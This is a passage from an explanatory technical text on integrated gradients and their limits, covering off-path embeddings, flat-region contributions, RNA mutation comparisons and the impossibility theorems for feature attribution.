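With "bad" as the baseline, the path runs between two texts that differ in one token. By completeness, that token's score is then the exact effect of replacing "bad" with "good", however nonlinear the function is along the path. This corrects the errors of the first-order estimate, provided the numerical sum has enough points.

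But the swap effect is the difference between two outputs, so two forward passes are enough to compute it. Integrated gradients with 20 points would take 20 forward and 20 backward passes to approximate the same number. The method would also divide the effect among the coordinates of the embedding, which is seldom of interest.

Integrated gradients add information when two texts differ in several tokens. Two forward passes give only the total difference in the model's output, while integrated gradients divide it among the positions. To find the effect of changing just one of those tokens, we would still have to run the model with that change alone.

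### Points on the path that are not texts

The integration path passes through vectors that don't correspond to any text. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, object that these vectors can be far from any word's embedding. A model learns to work with real embeddings, so its gradients elsewhere may be a poor guide to how it uses words.

In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues defended the intermediate inputs on the path for a network that makes predictions about molecules, whose inputs include one-hot vectors for atom types. No molecule contains a half-strength carbon atom, but they argued that it is still a valid input. The network's operations all treat their inputs as continuous numbers, and every value on the path stays between 0 and 1, so they didn't expect these inputs to be spurious for the network. They also speculated that scaling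 the input up from zero activates the network's ReLUs one after another, which reveals most of the steps that contribute to the prediction.

The scores did reveal a real limitation of one of these networks. Several carbon atoms in a molecule all scored exactly 0.0043, although they had different neighbours, because the network treated them as identical. It had only one convolution layer, which was not enough to fully combine information about atoms and bonds.

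Still, the defence shows only that the network can compute an output at these points, not that this output is related to the output on real inputs. As an earlier section explained, the outputs on texts don't determine the function between them, and how the function behaves there can change the integrated scores.

Suppose a and b are each 1 if a word is present and 0 if padding takes its place, and the output is a + b. Each word scores 1. Now add the term 6a(1 − a)b, which is zero on all four possible texts because a is either 0 or 1. On the path, where a = b = α, the extra term changes the score for a by

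∫₀¹ 6(1 − 2α)α dα = −1

and the score for b by

∫₀¹ 6α(1 − α) dα = 1

The scores become 0 and 2, although the model's output on every text is unchanged and removing either word still lowers that output by 1. Completeness fixes the total of the scores, which depends only on the two ends of the path, but not how that total is divided between the words. If the baseline consists of zero vectors instead of padding, even the total depends on an input that doesn't correspond to any text.

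Sanyal and Ren's remedy is a path that stays closer to real words. Starting from a word's embedding, their method does the following:

1. Choose another token from the vocabulary, usually one with a nearby embedding.
2. Adjust any coordinate of that embedding that doesn't lie between the word and the baseline, which is the padding token.
3. Use the result as the next point on the path, and repeat from the chosen token.

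They tested this on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, each trained on three sets of film reviews. For each method, they replaced the 20% of words with the highest scores with padding and measured the average change in the log probability of the predicted class. For DistilBERT on one set of short reviews, the change was −0.950 with ordinary integrated gradients and −1.259 with the better version of the new method, which means the probability typically fell to 39% and 28% of its original value, respectively. The new method did better on this measure in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

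This doesn't establish that closeness to words caused the improvement. Sanyal and Ren report an average correlation of only 0.32 between closeness and the change in log probability, with values from −0.68 to 1.00. Each correlation appears to compare only three methods. Choosing tokens at random from the whole vocabulary also produced about 90% of the improvement for DistilBERT on one dataset and about two thirds on another.

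The more irregular path also makes the numerical sum less accurate, because the points can be far apart. With 30 points, the total was off by 4.9% on average for DistilBERT. Repeatedly adding midpoints between neighbours reduced this error to 1.9% but weakened the result on the padding test, from −1.259 to −1.181. If the new path's advantage came from a more accurate integral, we would expect that result to improve.

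### Scores from the flat part of the path

Integrated gradients are meant to avoid relying on the flat region around the input, but the path still passes through it. To measure how much this matters for images, Miglani and colleagues split each path where the logit had completed 90% of its rise and computed separate scores for the two parts.

By completeness, the scores from the flat part add up to only 10% of the total, but individual pixels often got more of their score from the flat part than from the rising part. The vector of pixel scores from the flat part was on average 2.48 times as long as the vector from the rising part for Inception-v3, 1.77 times for ResNet-50, and 1.73 times for VGG-19. The flat part can contribute this much because large positive and negative scores cancel in the total, and because it often covers more of the path.

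Leaving out the flat part of the path improved the scores. Miglani and colleagues compared the effects of blanking out the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked pixels. On their measure of the difference, where higher is better, the results for Inception-v3 were 0.284 for the rising part alone, 0.249 for the full path and 0.157 for the flat part alone.

In the film classifier, the flat part contributes exactly 10% of the score for "good", because only one coordinate matters and nothing can cancel. A real text has thousands of coordinates, so cancellation is possible, but these experiments don't show how common it is in language models.

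Walker and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the slope of the output along the path, f′(α), so that flat regions count for little. They report that this worked better on images than integrated gradients and several variants. They also claim that it keeps the same axioms, including completeness, but the weighted scores add up to

∫₀¹ f′(α)² dα

which generally differs from F(x) − F(x′). For "good" in the film classifier, it is 0.333 instead of 0.482.

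### A comparison with every possible mutation

Valencia and Hendrix (2023), in *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, measured the exact effect of every single-letter change to RNA molecules, using networks that predict whether a molecule encodes a protein. One network made only this prediction, while a more accurate one also learned to output the beginning of the protein. A molecule of 1,200 letters, the maximum length they used, has 3,600 possible single-letter changes.

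They compared the exact effects with the first-order swap formula and with an estimate from integrated gradients, whose baseline gave all four letters a value of 0.25 at every position. They describe this estimate as naive, because completeness guarantees only the sum of the scores. Scores for one large change, in which every position moves at once, don't give the separate effects of many small changes.

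The published formula also has a simpler problem. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a certain letter is A and 0 otherwise. Replacing A with C changes the output by −1, but the formula predicts a change of +0.75. If the experiment used the formula as printed, we can learn little about integrated gradients from its results for this estimate.

Valencia and Hendrix therefore developed a version aimed at single changes. To estimate the effect of changing a letter to G, it follows a path towards a sequence made entirely of Gs, but stops after a fraction β of the distance. If h_G and h_A are the one-hot entries for G and for the current letter A, the estimate works out as

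predicted change ∝ average of ∂F/∂h_G − average of ∂F/∂h_A

where both averages are taken along the path. This is the swap formula with averaged gradients. The best values of β were 0.25 for the more accurate network and 0.1 for the simpler one, so short paths worked better than long ones. A likely reason is that the path changes every letter at once, so its later points have little to do with a single mutation.

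With these settings, the new estimates matched the exact effects better than the swap formula did. But the network mattered more than the method, since even the best gradient method for the more accurate network did substantially worse than the worst one for the simpler network.

Averaging hid many of these errors. Valencia and Hendrix divided the molecules into 25 regions and averaged the sizes of the effects in each region across many molecules. They then correlated the averages from the new estimates with those from the exact effects:

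| Network | Molecules that encode a protein | Molecules that do not |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate network | 0.830 | 0.969 |
| Simpler network | 0.997 | 0.996 |

These correlations are high even for the network whose individual effects the method estimated poorly. The method can therefore help find regions that matter in general, and they used it this way on about 52,000 molecules. That took slightly more than one GPU-day, and they estimate that running every mutation would have taken 7 to 22 times as long. They advise others to check gradient estimates against exact mutations before relying on them, which applies equally to text.

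### What a complete score leaves open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that it is not safe in general to infer from a high score that changing the feature would change the output, or from a score near zero that it would not. People often make both inferences. The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients have both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

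Suppose we want to decide which of two ways a model behaves when one feature changes near the input, such as whether the output rises or falls. We may use any rule, as long as it looks only at the scores. Let the rule's specificity be its lowest chance of a correct answer for models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity the same for models with the second. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

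specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, which has a specificity and a sensitivity of ½, already reaches this limit.

The proof constructs two models with opposite behaviour near the input but the same score. The score also depends on the function between that neighbourhood and the baseline, so changing the function there can give the score any value without affecting the behaviour near the input. The theorem assumes that the possible models include such functions, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size. Bilodeau and colleagues prove it for continuous inputs and say the same proof works for discrete features with more than a few values.

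In the film classifier, integrating the logit's gradient along the path from "bad" to "good" gives a score of 8. The score would still be 8 if the logit for "fine" were −20 instead of 2, as long as the function stayed smooth and the logits for "bad" and "good" didn't change. The score is therefore the exact effect of replacing "bad" with "good", but we can't infer from it what replacing "good" with "fine" would do.

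Attribution methods might work better on trained models than a theorem about every possible model implies, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on five datasets of tables and three of images. They tried to infer from each feature's score whether raising the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

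They didn't test text, where the scores seem to carry at least some information about edits. In Harbecke and Alt's comparison, integrated gradients matched the effects of deleting words better than gradient × input did, but the match was still too weak for a single word's score to reliably predict the effect of deleting that word.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model on enough changed inputs to find out. Testing a specific token swap takes only one run, but testing continuous features can take many. Their example needs about 20,000 runs to check whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features, even with a known limit on how steep the function can be.
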